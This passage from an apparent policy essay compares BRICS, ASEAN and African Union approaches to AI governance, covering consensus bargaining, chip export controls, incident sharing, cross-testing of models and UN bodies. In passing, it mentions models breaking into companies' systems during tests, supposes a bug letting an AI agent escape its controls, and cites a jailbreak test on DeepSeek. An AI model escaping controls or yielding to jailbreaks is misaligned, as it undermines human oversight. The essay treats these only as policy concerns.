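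It would have more trouble with words that the texts share but use differently, such as "rights". BRICS leaders mention "fundamental rights" once, without explaining them, and never use the phrase "human rights". Several of the rights they describe belong to countries, such as the right to develop AI and to set their own rules for it. In the African strategy, rights belong mainly to people, and the Union names the documents that contain them. Both groups could accept a code that promised to "uphold rights in AI", but a government and its critics could then quote it against each other.

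The meaning of "safety" varies even more. The British and Japanese institutes use it mainly to refer to the capabilities and behaviour of advanced models. In the African strategy, a safe and secure system is above all one that keeps intruders out and doesn't leak data, although the same chapter covers disinformation and weapons. ASEAN's 2024 guide focuses more on physical and personal harm, and uses the example of a driver who needs to take over from a self-driving car. BRICS leaders stress fraud and cyberattacks. They also call for prudence on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Their stated worry there is that a few countries or companies might control it and make everyone else dependent. If these groups jointly promised to invest in "AI safety", one might buy better network security while another paid for tests of models' knowledge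 of biology.

Sovereignty causes a similar problem. BRICS leaders mostly use the idea to protect a government's freedom to regulate as it likes. The African Union also worries that foreign technology will undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties, and notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. It is willing to share some authority to deal with this. Its strategy proposes an independent regional ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies, while BRICS leaders proposed nothing comparable.

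All three regional groups use some version of "human-centred", but they emphasise different things. The BRICS version includes "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". ASEAN's includes a warning against "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. The African Union's "people-centred" principle is mainly about development, such as tools for farmers and clinics in remote areas. These aims are compatible, but a company could meet one and ignore the others.

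Testing has the most practical gaps. None of the texts requires anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. ASEAN's 2025 guide has sections on testing and incident reporting, but treats the risks of highly advanced models as a matter for the future because they were "not widespread in ASEAN". That was reasonable in January 2025 but is harder to defend now that models have broken into real companies' systems during tests. Updating the guide would be a sensible early task for the ASEAN network.

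A code built from these texts would also leave out most military AI. The African Union goes furthest in addressing it, warning that AI systems could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to respond to the other's preparations. It wants an expert group to study such risks. Even a civilian code would need to deal with systems that move from civilian to military use, such as cameras that the police buy and the army later uses at a border.

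### A hard case: facial recognition at a bus station

Suppose the police in a capital city install cameras at the main bus station. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist and alerts an officer when it finds a match. Most people on the list are wanted for violent crimes, but the interior ministry has added the organisers of a recent protest. The case is plausible, since Ugandan police already use facial recognition.

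None of the four texts forbids the cameras. Under the BRICS statement, the ministry could present them as AI for "security", one of the sectors in which leaders want to support AI "in accordance with national laws and priorities". The leaders also call for human oversight, accountability and independent audits for bias, so the ministry would need to put these in place. But they set no limit on who may be on a watchlist. If national law lets the ministry add protesters, the protesters would have little basis in the statement for objecting.

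ASEAN's 2024 guide may not cover police, since its stated scope is "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", though it addresses governments as well as companies and takes several of its examples from Singapore's public sector. If it applied, the cameras would probably count as high-risk because a mistake could put someone in a cell, and an officer would then need full control over each decision. The guide warns that people who review a system's output can start approving it out of habit. It also suggests that people should be able to request a review of decisions that seriously affect them.

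ASEAN's advice on facial recognition is about accuracy. The guide notes that some systems have failed to recognise the faces of dark-skinned women, and it advises developers to check whether the training data represents the local population. A more accurate system would be less likely to mistake a traveller for a murderer, but it would also identify the protest organisers more reliably. One Asia Lawyers (2026), a law firm, points out that the guide neither bans any category of AI nor defines which systems are high-risk, so the police could also argue that their system is not high-risk.

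The African strategy gives the organisers more support. It lists policing among the public services that AI could improve and unlawful surveillance among the risks. A minister might argue that surveillance is lawful whenever national law permits it. The organisers could reply that the watchlist is still unlawful under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the Union promises AI will respect. This treaty protects expression and assembly and binds nearly every African state. It contains no explicit right to privacy, but the strategy also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does.

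The strategy also calls for independent national bodies that can enforce standards and provide remedies, and for public registers of AI systems that explain how to complain. In a country with both, the organisers could find out about the cameras and challenge them. In other countries, they would still have a good argument against the cameras but no new way to pursue it.

The New Delhi Declaration would leave every question open. Its security section is about securing AI systems themselves, and it has nothing on policing or personal data.

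Some governments could choose whichever text suited them. Egypt and Ethiopia have endorsed three of the four texts, as members of BRICS and the African Union and as signatories in New Delhi. If the bus station were in Cairo or Addis Ababa, the ministry could answer a complaint based on the African strategy by saying that it complied with the other two.

Even the principle on which BRICS, ASEAN and the African Union agree, human control, settles less than it seems to. Suppose that 100,000 people pass the cameras each day and five of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90 per cent of the people on the list and wrongly matches one in a thousand of everyone else. On an average day it would produce:

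- correct alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- false alerts: 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are wrong: 100 ÷ (100 + 4.5) ≈ 96 per cent

These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical when a system searches a large crowd for a few people. The supplier could truthfully advertise a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent. Even with a human in control every time, the police would detain about a hundred innocent people a day if an officer held each flagged person for ten minutes while checking the match.

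To deal with the case, a code would have to be more specific. It could limit watchlists to people wanted for certain serious crimes, require a judge's approval and cap the number of false alerts. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. Even for those purposes, police normally need approval from a court or independent authority first.

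### The ladder from principles to binding duties

Governments can commit themselves to a code in stages. Each step usually leaves less room for interpretation and gives them more to negotiate.

| Step | What states agree on | At the bus station | Existing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common principles | Broad aims | Humans stay in control | All four |
| Shared definitions | What the words cover | What counts as a false match or a human check | The ASEAN guides, in part |
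| Technical standards | How to measure and document | Which faces to test, and how to report errors for different groups | An aim for BRICS and the African Union |
| Mutual recognition | Accepting one another's test results | Ghana accepts a Kenyan laboratory's report | None |
| Binding duties | Legal consequences for failing to comply | No court approval, no cameras | None on AI specifically |

ASEAN and the African Union define AI differently. ASEAN covers any machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of objectives. The African Union describes systems that simulate human intelligence, with abilities such as learning, adapting and reasoning. A fixed formula that scores loan applicants from their income and debts would probably meet ASEAN's definition, but it might not meet the African Union's, because it doesn't learn. BRICS leaders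 and the New Delhi signatories did not define AI. If members of a compact agreed to register "all AI systems used by government" without a shared definition, one might list thousands and another a dozen.

ASEAN has done the most useful work at this level. Its 2024 guide separates developers, who build a system, from deployers, who put it to use, which helps in deciding who should report a failure. It also distinguishes between systems that only advise a person, those that act under a person's supervision, and those that act alone. It sorts risk by how likely and how severe the harm is but sets no numerical thresholds, so two governments could put the same product in different categories.

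Technical standards turn definitions into procedures. ASEAN's guide recommends AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that tests systems for fairness, explainability and robustness. Two ministries using it could at least compare results, but no rule requires anyone to use it and each user can decide what score is good enough, so it is not yet a regional standard. BRICS leaders also want common standards, but they worry that richer countries or large companies will use them to keep smaller competitors out of the market. A regional institute could ease that worry by publishing free test methods that a start-up could afford to follow.

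With mutual recognition, a company tests a product once and sells it in several countries. ASEAN members agreed to this for electrical goods in 2002, and accept test reports from one another's approved laboratories. AI would be harder because a developer can quickly change a chatbot after it has been tested. An agreement would have to tie each report to a particular version and specify how large a change requires a new test. Members would also have to trust one another's laboratories, which joint tests would make easier.

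The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the EU's enforceable AI Act with ASEAN's voluntary guidance. In the African Union, the African Charter and the Malabo convention on cybersecurity and personal data bind the states that have ratified them. Neither is about AI, but both could apply to the cameras.

More precise rules aren't always more binding. The African Charter binds states but is written in general terms, and AI Verify's detailed tests are voluntary. States might more readily accept a narrow binding duty, such as publishing the results of a standard test, than a broad one to make all AI safe.

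The steps also don't have to come in order. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter, called for states to maintain human control over AI and for this requirement to become a human rights principle. If that happened, African governments could have a legal duty of human control before they had agreed what it meant in a specific setting, such as a bus station. Courts and the Commission would then have to define it through individual complaints, which is slow but would base the definition on real cases.

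### Whether a thin code is worth having

Supporters of a short, general and voluntary code can point out that countries are willing to sign one. The United States and Britain declined to endorse the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but both endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later. A common text also gives officials a reason to keep meeting, and a junior regulator who wants to test a system can cite something the country's leaders have approved.

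A thin text sometimes leads to further commitments. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, but it became the basis for two treaties that came into force in 1976. ASEAN has moved faster. Its 2024 guide recommended a working group on AI governance and new guidance on generative AI, and it had both by January 2025. Its leaders agreed to create the safety network that October. This is decent evidence that a voluntary text can lead to further cooperation, though Malaysia's ambitions as chair probably mattered more to the network than the guide did, and ASEAN has so far moved mainly from one voluntary arrangement to another.

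Critics can reply that a thin code makes disagreement harder to see. IANS describes the New Delhi Declaration as reflecting a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. The signatories do agree on the benefits of AI, but the declaration sets no limits, and a reader could easily take the long list of signatories as a sign that they agree on those too. Fortune found the summit strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", and reports that some people who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

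A more serious objection is that the code can protect a government from scrutiny. The ministry with the protest watchlist could tell journalists that it follows the BRICS guidelines and supports the New Delhi Declaration, and both claims might well be true. A government that controls national law can hardly break a code that leaves the difficult questions to that law. The African strategy is less open to this objection because it appeals to standards outside national law, though it is no more binding on AI than the others.

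The objection is convincing against a code that contains only principles, but weaker if the code includes even one promise that outsiders can check. The best candidate is the register proposed in the African strategy, in which each government would list the AI systems that its ministries and police use, the people they affect, any incidents, and how to complain. The compact could add the date of each system's last independent test. Members could keep the register without agreeing on whether facial recognition is acceptable, and a small state could do so with a few staff.

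Interior ministries would almost certainly ask to exempt their own systems, and some members would refuse to sign without that exemption. The code could allow it but require governments to publish the number of systems they had withheld. Protest organisers might still not learn about the cameras at a bus station, but they would know that the police were using undisclosed systems and could ask their parliament why.

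## Reaching agreement among states with conflicting interests

Under a consensus rule, a state can let a text pass without liking it, but any single state can block it for everyone. A government that wants to keep its police systems off a public register could therefore stop the whole compact by refusing to sign. BRICS leaders recommitted themselves to consensus near the start of their September declaration, published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), so a compact among all of them would almost certainly start from that rule.

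### What the consensus rule costs

Suppose, as an invented example, that five states are negotiating a compact with five possible levels of obligation. Each level includes the ones below it:

1. Endorse common principles.
2. Publish a register of government AI systems.
3. Test those systems every year.
4. Report serious incidents to the other members.
5. Let joint teams test models before release.

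State A would accept level 1 at most, B level 2, C and D level 4, and E level 5. Each would sign anything up to its limit and object to anything above it. Consensus therefore yields level 1, even though three of the five would accept level 4. If C, D and E went ahead as a voluntary group, they could adopt level 4 among themselves. Any group can go only as high as its least willing member:

| Size of group | Members | Highest level all accept | Members × level |
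|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | D, E | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | E | 5 | 5 |

The last column is a crude score that gives equal weight to every level and every state. The group of three scores highest, but the score would be misleading if A were the only state with leading AI developers. C, D and E would then share information about faults in A's models but receive none from A's companies, which know the most about those faults.

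A majority vote would also produce level 4, but it would bind A and B to duties they had already refused, and they could leave. Negotiators more often use side payments, opt-outs or staged entry.

With side payments, the willing states compensate the reluctant ones. Suppose moving to level 4 would cost A $30 million a year and B $10 million, in staff, lost sales and embarrassment. If having both at level 4 is worth $15 million a year to each of C, D and E, the three can cover the $40 million and still gain. If it is worth only $12 million to each, they can't. A also has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Ramaphosa's proposal offered a side payment of this kind by pairing rules with investment in AI capacity. Money works less well when the objection concerns security, since few governments would sell details of their intelligence services' systems at a price their neighbours could afford.

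Opt-outs let all five states sign a level 4 text while A and B exempt themselves from the parts they dislike. The states' actual obligations are then at levels 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4, which is better than all five being at level 1. But A could read the other states' incident reports without sending any, so the text should give each state only the kinds of report it provides. ASEAN's charter has a formula, "ASEAN minus X", that allows some economic commitments to go ahead without every member. Members must first agree by consensus to use it, so a state that doesn't want to take part must still agree to let the others proceed.

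Staged entry suits a state that is willing to join but not ready. Such a state might lack the staff for an incident office today but be able to run one in five years with some training. ASEAN, for example, gave Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam several extra years to cut their tariffs on other members' goods. The founding text should set the whole timetable, because if each stage needed a new consensus, any member could block it.

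### The foreign ministers' meeting of May 2026

BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026 and failed to agree on a joint statement. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran had struck targets in the Gulf states. According to The Wire's *Iran-UAE Deadlock Precludes Joint Statement at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), the United Arab Emirates wanted the ministers to condemn Iran, while Iran wanted them to blame the United States and Israel for starting the war. Deputy ministers had failed to settle the same dispute in April.

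BRICS ministers failed to issue a joint statement, so India, as host, issued a chair's statement instead. A chair's statement is the chair's own account of a meeting, and other members don't have to endorse it. India said there were "differing views among some members" about the Middle East (Saaliq, 2026, *BRICS ministers fail to issue a joint statement*).

The disagreement appears in only three of the document's 63 paragraphs, all of which Backer (2026) reproduces in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*. One records the differing views on the war. The other two, on the Palestinian territories and the Red Sea, have footnotes saying that "a member" had reservations, and The Wire's sources identified that member as Iran. The footnotes let the member opt out of these two paragraphs, which kept them in the text.

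The paragraph on AI, which includes the commitment to carry out the leaders' 2025 statement, has no footnote. Ministers had made that commitment in a joint text in September 2025, before the war, according to a BRICS media statement (2025). The commitment therefore lost its joint status in May because of a dispute unrelated to AI. A separate AI text might have avoided this, although Iran or the UAE could also have delayed that text to win a concession on the war.

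Members also disagreed about matters other than the war. The Wire describes a chair's statement from the April 2025 ministers' meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where Egypt and Ethiopia objected to a paragraph on UN Security Council reform. India's World's *The Delhi Meeting* (2026) blames the group's enlargement, which brought in regional rivals, and calls consensus "the binding constraint" on hard cases. Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. If each member had an independent 5 per cent chance of blocking a text, five members would fail to agree 23 per cent of the time and ten members 40 per cent. Real objections are not independent, and adding two states on opposite sides of a war makes agreement much less likely than adding two at random.

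### Why the leaders could agree in September

Leaders adopted a joint declaration on 12 September, although the war had become no less divisive. Singh (2026) reports in *BRICS adopts joint declaration, urges 'maximum restraint' in Mideast* that the United States and Iran had resumed strikes on each other after a pause for much of August.

The changes were mainly to the wording. Negotiators worked until 4 am on the day of adoption (Jacob, *BRICS reaches consensus on joint statement after marathon negotiations*, 2026). Iran had worried that a general phrase would obscure its complaint about the attack, and the UAE wanted recognition of Iranian attacks on its territory. The compromise reportedly rested on broad principles, such as opposing unprovoked aggression and respecting sovereignty (The Pioneer, *BRICS reaches consensus on New Delhi declaration after West Asia differences*, 2026). Each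 government could tell people at home that these principles condemned the other side.

India had also prepared well. *How India Bridged Iran-UAE Divide To Secure BRICS Joint Declaration* (Ahmad, 2026) cites diplomats who said the approach followed two earlier texts that avoided blaming particular countries. One came from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia, India and Iran, and the other from India's G20 summit in 2023. As chair, India would have kept alternative wording ready in case a member rejected a sentence. Officials usually settle 90 to 95 per cent of a text before it reaches the foreign ministers.

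Leaders can also make concessions that ministers can't, and a failed summit would have embarrassed all of them. The Lowy Institute's *BRICS grits its teeth through a New Delhi breakthrough* notes that Iran's president met Abu Dhabi's crown prince in New Delhi, the highest-level contact between the two countries since the war began. India had reasons to want a moderate text and, according to Outlook India's *Behind The Delhi Declaration* (2026), resisted an anti-Western stance.

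The leaders found wording at level 1 of the five-state example that nobody would block, without persuading anyone to accept a higher level. That works for a declaration, which is partly meant to show that the group can still agree, but it would ruin a test report. If testers found that one company's model gave dangerous medical advice in Amharic, a report written the same way would say that "some models" need improvement. Every member could sign it, but an Ethiopian hospital would not learn which product to avoid.

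Ahmad describes a more promising technique. The Shanghai group's statement lists the countries that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and omits India. A BRICS text on AI could similarly name the states that accept a duty to report incidents. The other states would only have to tolerate the list, and could join it later.

### Members' interests in AI

Iran and the UAE were not arguing about AI in May, but several other divisions in BRICS bear on it directly. The last two columns of this table are judgements about what each government would probably want, based on its position:

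| Members | Position | Would probably want | Would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Leading developer with limited access to American chips | Foreign users for its models and a larger role in writing rules | Outside testing before release |
| Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia | Mostly buyers | Cheap models and test results that name products | Duties that might drive suppliers away |
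| India | Large buyer with a growing industry; rival of China | Tests and standards that China does not control | A body based in China; anti-American wording |
| Russia, Iran | Under Western sanctions | Computing power, software and partners | Scrutiny of state and military systems |
| United Arab Emirates | Investor and developer that relies on American chips | Good relations with Washington | Sharing sensitive data with Iran |

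China's position differs most from the others'. A duty to disclose test results would be a heavy burden for Chinese companies but a very light one for buyers, so an equal vote for each state would let the buyers set rules that apply mainly to China. This helps explain why China might prefer a body it has designed, such as the world AI organisation it has proposed. Buyers also have reasons to be careful, since several depend on free Chinese models.

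India and China have clashed over their border several times, and a fight in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. It is cautious about American technology too, and in early 2025 its finance ministry told staff to keep ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek off office devices. Relations with China have since improved, and the September summit brought Xi to India for the first time in seven years. But India still depends on Chinese supplies. In 2025 Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets left Indian carmakers short of parts, so China can pressure its partners much as the United States can with chips.

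Sanctions on Russia and Iran create risks for anyone who works with those countries. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU had placed sanctions on it, although India had imposed none of its own. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A joint testing body that ran on American cloud services and gave accounts to a sanctioned Russian institute could also be cut off, and might not have access to a court that would help.

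BRICS ministers agree far more about sanctions than about the war. In May they condemned unilateral sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which punish companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned target. Condemning sanctions is easy, but banks and technology companies in India or Brazil still have to decide whether to risk their American business.

### Chips, tariffs and suppliers

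In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and has since dealt with countries more individually. Each government therefore has a strong reason to protect its own relationship with Washington, which makes a joint position harder to reach.

The UAE has benefited from this approach. On 10 July 2026, the United States let the UAE's government and approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Commerce Department's stated reasons included the UAE's "key role" in the operation against Iran, so one BRICS member got better access to chips partly because it had helped in a war against another. In *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, Varghese (2026)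 expects the change to strengthen the UAE as a global centre for AI.

Four months later, in November, the United States did the opposite with other countries and began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of concern that buyers there might pass the technology on, as webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules* (2026) describes the aim as stopping China from using Nvidia's chips through data centres abroad. By 26 November Nvidia had halted shipments to Southeast Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

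Brazil and Indonesia are full members of BRICS, and Malaysia and Thailand are partners. Malaysia is also the planned home of ASEAN's safety network. A government that wants its chip supply back has to convince the US government that Chinese users can't access the chips. That government would then find it awkward to host a joint laboratory with Chinese engineers in a data centre full of Nvidia hardware.

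Malaysia had already felt this pressure in 2025. In May, just after the United States warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips. The ministry withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. The timing makes American influence very likely, though it doesn't prove that Washington dictated either decision.

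While BRICS leaders were meeting in Rio in July 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on any country that sided with the group's "anti-American policies". In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The second threat is more relevant to an AI compact, because a rule requiring developers to hand over their test results would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. Washington could call such a rule discriminatory even if the text treated every company alike.

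Such threats sometimes work. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But Brazil continued to prosecute its former president Jair Bolsonaro despite a 50 per cent tariff that Trump had linked to the case. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of these tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the threat, but the president can still impose tariffs under other trade laws.

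The United States has both pressured India and partnered with it. In August 2025 India faced American tariffs of 50 per cent, half of which were a penalty for buying Russian oil. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to lower the rate and to trade more of the chips that data centres use. The same month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. India would probably object to a BRICS compact that left no room for those commitments.

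Outside pressure can lower the level a willing state will accept. Suppose state C in the five-state example buys its chips from the United States, and level 4 means sending incident reports to a body with Russian and Iranian officials on its staff. If US pressure lowers C's limit from 4 to 2, no group of three can go above level 2, even though the United States takes no part in the talks. Pressure could also backfire, since a country that loses its chip supply has more reason to invest in its own capacity or buy from China, though that would help Chinese suppliers much more than it would help independent testing.

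### Sharing model weaknesses and incident data

A state's willingness to share information about a fault depends on whose product has it. If an Egyptian hospital discovers that an imported diagnostic system misses tumours, Egypt gains by telling other buyers, who may know of a fix and can support a complaint. If the Chinese government learns of the same fault in a Chinese product, telling others could reduce the company's sales. Most BRICS members are buyers, so they would probably share a good deal, but China, which would have the most information to share, would also have the strongest reasons to withhold it.

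Chinese law adds another obstacle. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report security flaws in their software and hardware to the government within two days. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations, except the maker of the product. A trick that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards might not count as a security flaw, but a bug that let an AI agent escape its controls probably would. A laboratory in Shanghai might then break the law by warning colleagues in Bengaluru before the flaw was made public.

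Warnings about AI systems can stop when relations between states are strained, as river data from China to India did in 2017. China normally sends India measurements of river levels during the monsoon, which help to predict floods. During a border standoff that year, India said the data had not arrived. China blamed upgrades at its measuring stations, although Bangladesh was reportedly still receiving data on the same river. The exchange resumed in 2018.

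A simple model shows what would keep an exchange going. Suppose two states send each other incident reports every year. Each gains 3 from reading the other's reports and loses 2 by revealing its own, so both gain 1 a year if they cooperate. A state that reads without reporting gains 3, but if the other notices, it stops sharing for good and both get nothing afterwards. Let *q* be the chance each year that the other state notices, and δ the value a state puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. Honest reporting pays if

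δ ≥ 2 ÷ (2 + *q*)

If cheating is always obvious, a state has reason to keep to the agreement as long as it values next year at least 67 per cent as much as this year. If the other state has only an even chance of noticing, the figure rises to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example is a reason to think a joint body could help by making hidden incidents easier to spot. It could do this by matching governments' reports with buyers' complaints and news stories. It could do little to stop a government from cheating if that government expects a war next year and so cares much less about future exchanges.

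Members could sensibly begin by sharing information about fraud. In May, BRICS ministers expressed "serious concerns" about organised scam networks and wanted police, banks, telecoms companies and online platforms to share more information. Reports of cloned voices or AI-written scam messages would fit into that work, and governments would mostly be reporting on criminals rather than their own companies. Members could add reports of faults in commercial products once the exchange had worked for a few years. They would probably leave information about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models until last, if they shared it at all.

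### Testing a member's own models

A body owned by governments would sometimes have to criticise a company from one of its member countries. The host country could influence its staff, a large funder could threaten to cut its budget, and any member could try to delay a report. The body's work could also be biased against a member's companies. An Indian laboratory might be pleased to find faults in a Chinese model, and readers in China would suspect bias even if the work was sound.

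American testing of DeepSeek shows how much a result's credibility depends on who runs the test. In September 2025 the American institute reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. A difference this large probably reflects a real weakness. But the institute's mission included securing American dominance of AI standards, which gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the result.

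Test results would be harder to dismiss if several laboratories tested the same model. Suppose Chinese, Indian and Brazilian teams test a Chinese model and find unsafe answers in 4, 12 and 14 per cent of cases. The average is 10 per cent and the median is 12. If the Chinese team reported zero instead, the average would fall to 8.7 per cent but the median would stay at 12. If the Indian team exaggerated and reported 30, the median would rise only to 14. Publishing the median and all three results would therefore limit how far one biased team could distort the findings, though it wouldn't help if two of the three were biased in the same direction.

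Members should also agree on the questions and the passing score before anyone runs the test. Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, although they might guess, since a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings is probably Chinese. Even with blind grading, some questions would be unusable because members dispute the answers. If a test of accuracy asked which country Arunachal Pradesh belongs to, India and China would each mark the other's answer wrong. The body could leave such questions out, or publish the answers without scoring them, and still test whether a model helps with fraud or gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

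Brazil and Argentina offer the best precedent for checking a rival's technology. Both had secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both. Brazil has hidden parts of its enrichment machines behind panels to protect commercial secrets, while letting inspectors measure what goes in and comes out. AI testers could similarly put questions to a model on the developer's own computers without copying it.

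Brazil and Argentina had similar facilities, so each revealed about as much as it learned about the other. The comparison is weaker for BRICS, where China would open far more to inspection than it could inspect in return. India, Russia and the UAE have their own models, such as the UAE's Falcon series, and if they all submitted them, China would at least not be the only country under examination. The body could also test the leading American models through ordinary paid access, where the companies' terms allowed it, and publish those results alongside the Chinese ones.

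### When rivals have kept cooperating

The New Development Bank is the strongest evidence that BRICS members can run an institution together while disagreeing about much else. It held its annual meeting in Moscow on 14 and 15 May, the same two days on which BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree in New Delhi. In December 2020, six months after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on the border, the Shanghai-based bank agreed to lend India $1 billion for rural jobs.

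Its rules help to explain this. The five founders put in equal capital and received equal votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, and the most important ones need four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes, so no single country has a veto. The founders also divided the prestige, with China getting the headquarters, India choosing the first president, and South Africa getting the first regional office. Borrowers clearly want the loans, and the bank's staff judge the projects, which keeps most loans out of summit politics.

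The bank was still vulnerable to outside pressure. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended new business in Russia, one of its equal owners. The bank borrows from international investors, and lending to a heavily sanctioned country could have made that borrowing much more expensive. An AI testing body would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on American chips or cloud services.

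BRICS governments also have a joint reserve fund, the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, meant to lend to members in a currency crisis. In May ministers agreed to bring in newer members "on a voluntary basis". This is a useful precedent for a smaller group on AI, because it shows that BRICS doesn't require every member to join every scheme. In a speech published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, an Indian official cited the bank and the fund as proof that members could create "credible alternatives". The fund is weaker proof than the bank, since there is no public record of it lending to a member in a crisis.

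Even more hostile governments have sometimes cooperated on science. Iran and Israel were both founding members of SESAME, a research centre in Jordan whose particle accelerator opened in 2017. Researchers share the accelerator, which no member could easily have afforded alone, and their results don't embarrass any member's industry. Even so, sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its share.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, so that neither attacks one by mistake. They did so even in January 2026, eight months after they had fired missiles at each other. Yet in April 2025 India suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers that had survived several wars. The lists are short, both sides give the same thing, and withholding them would bring no advantage, whereas water gives the upstream country something to bargain with. An exchange of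 AI incident reports would be more likely to survive a dispute if, like the lists, it required the same short form from every member on a fixed date.

Routine BRICS work also continued through the quarrel over Iran. According to El Ciudadano's text of the declaration, officials, experts, businesses and others held more than four hundred meetings in thirty Indian cities during the year. India's World argues that BRICS's lack of formal ways to manage crises or settle disputes pushes everyday cooperation towards economic and technical subjects, where agreement is easier. AI testing is technical, but its results can cost a company money, so it would soon become political unless the rules protected it.

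Three or four states could set up a small testing body that copies much of the New Development Bank's design. They could contribute equally, decide the budget by majority vote and leave the findings to the staff. Other countries could join later on published terms, as Bangladesh, the UAE and Egypt did with the bank. The UAE joined in 2021, more than two years before it became a BRICS member.

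## How a regional body would fit with the UN and other international bodies

A testing body founded by three or four states would have to work alongside several international ones, none of which can make a company hand over a model. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, nine countries and the EU run a network of institutes, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

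| Body | Mandate | Members | Powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess the evidence on AI | 40 experts | Publishes reports; does not prescribe policy | Preliminary report out in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yearly discussion among governments and others | Open to all UN member states | None over states or companies | First met in July 2026; next meets in May 2027 |
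| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Develop shared methods for testing AI | Nine countries and the EU | None over states or companies | Operating since November 2024 |
| WAICO | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance | 38 founding members | No known powers over companies | Treaty signed; organisation still being set up |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

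The UN General Assembly set the terms for both UN bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The United Nations (2026) reports that the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, co-chair the panel. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that members come from every UN region and serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments and companies.

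The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A summary from Fudan University describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel will also publish short thematic briefs between its yearly reports. Its remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. The panel can read published research without American help, but it may learn less about what American companies haven't published.

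According to Mila, the chairs see the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. A health ministry in Malawi can use it for free, but it won't cover chatbots that nobody has tested in Chichewa.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. If every delegation had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 13 hours, most of the two days. A meeting that size is useful for finding out what governments want but poorly suited to comparing test results.

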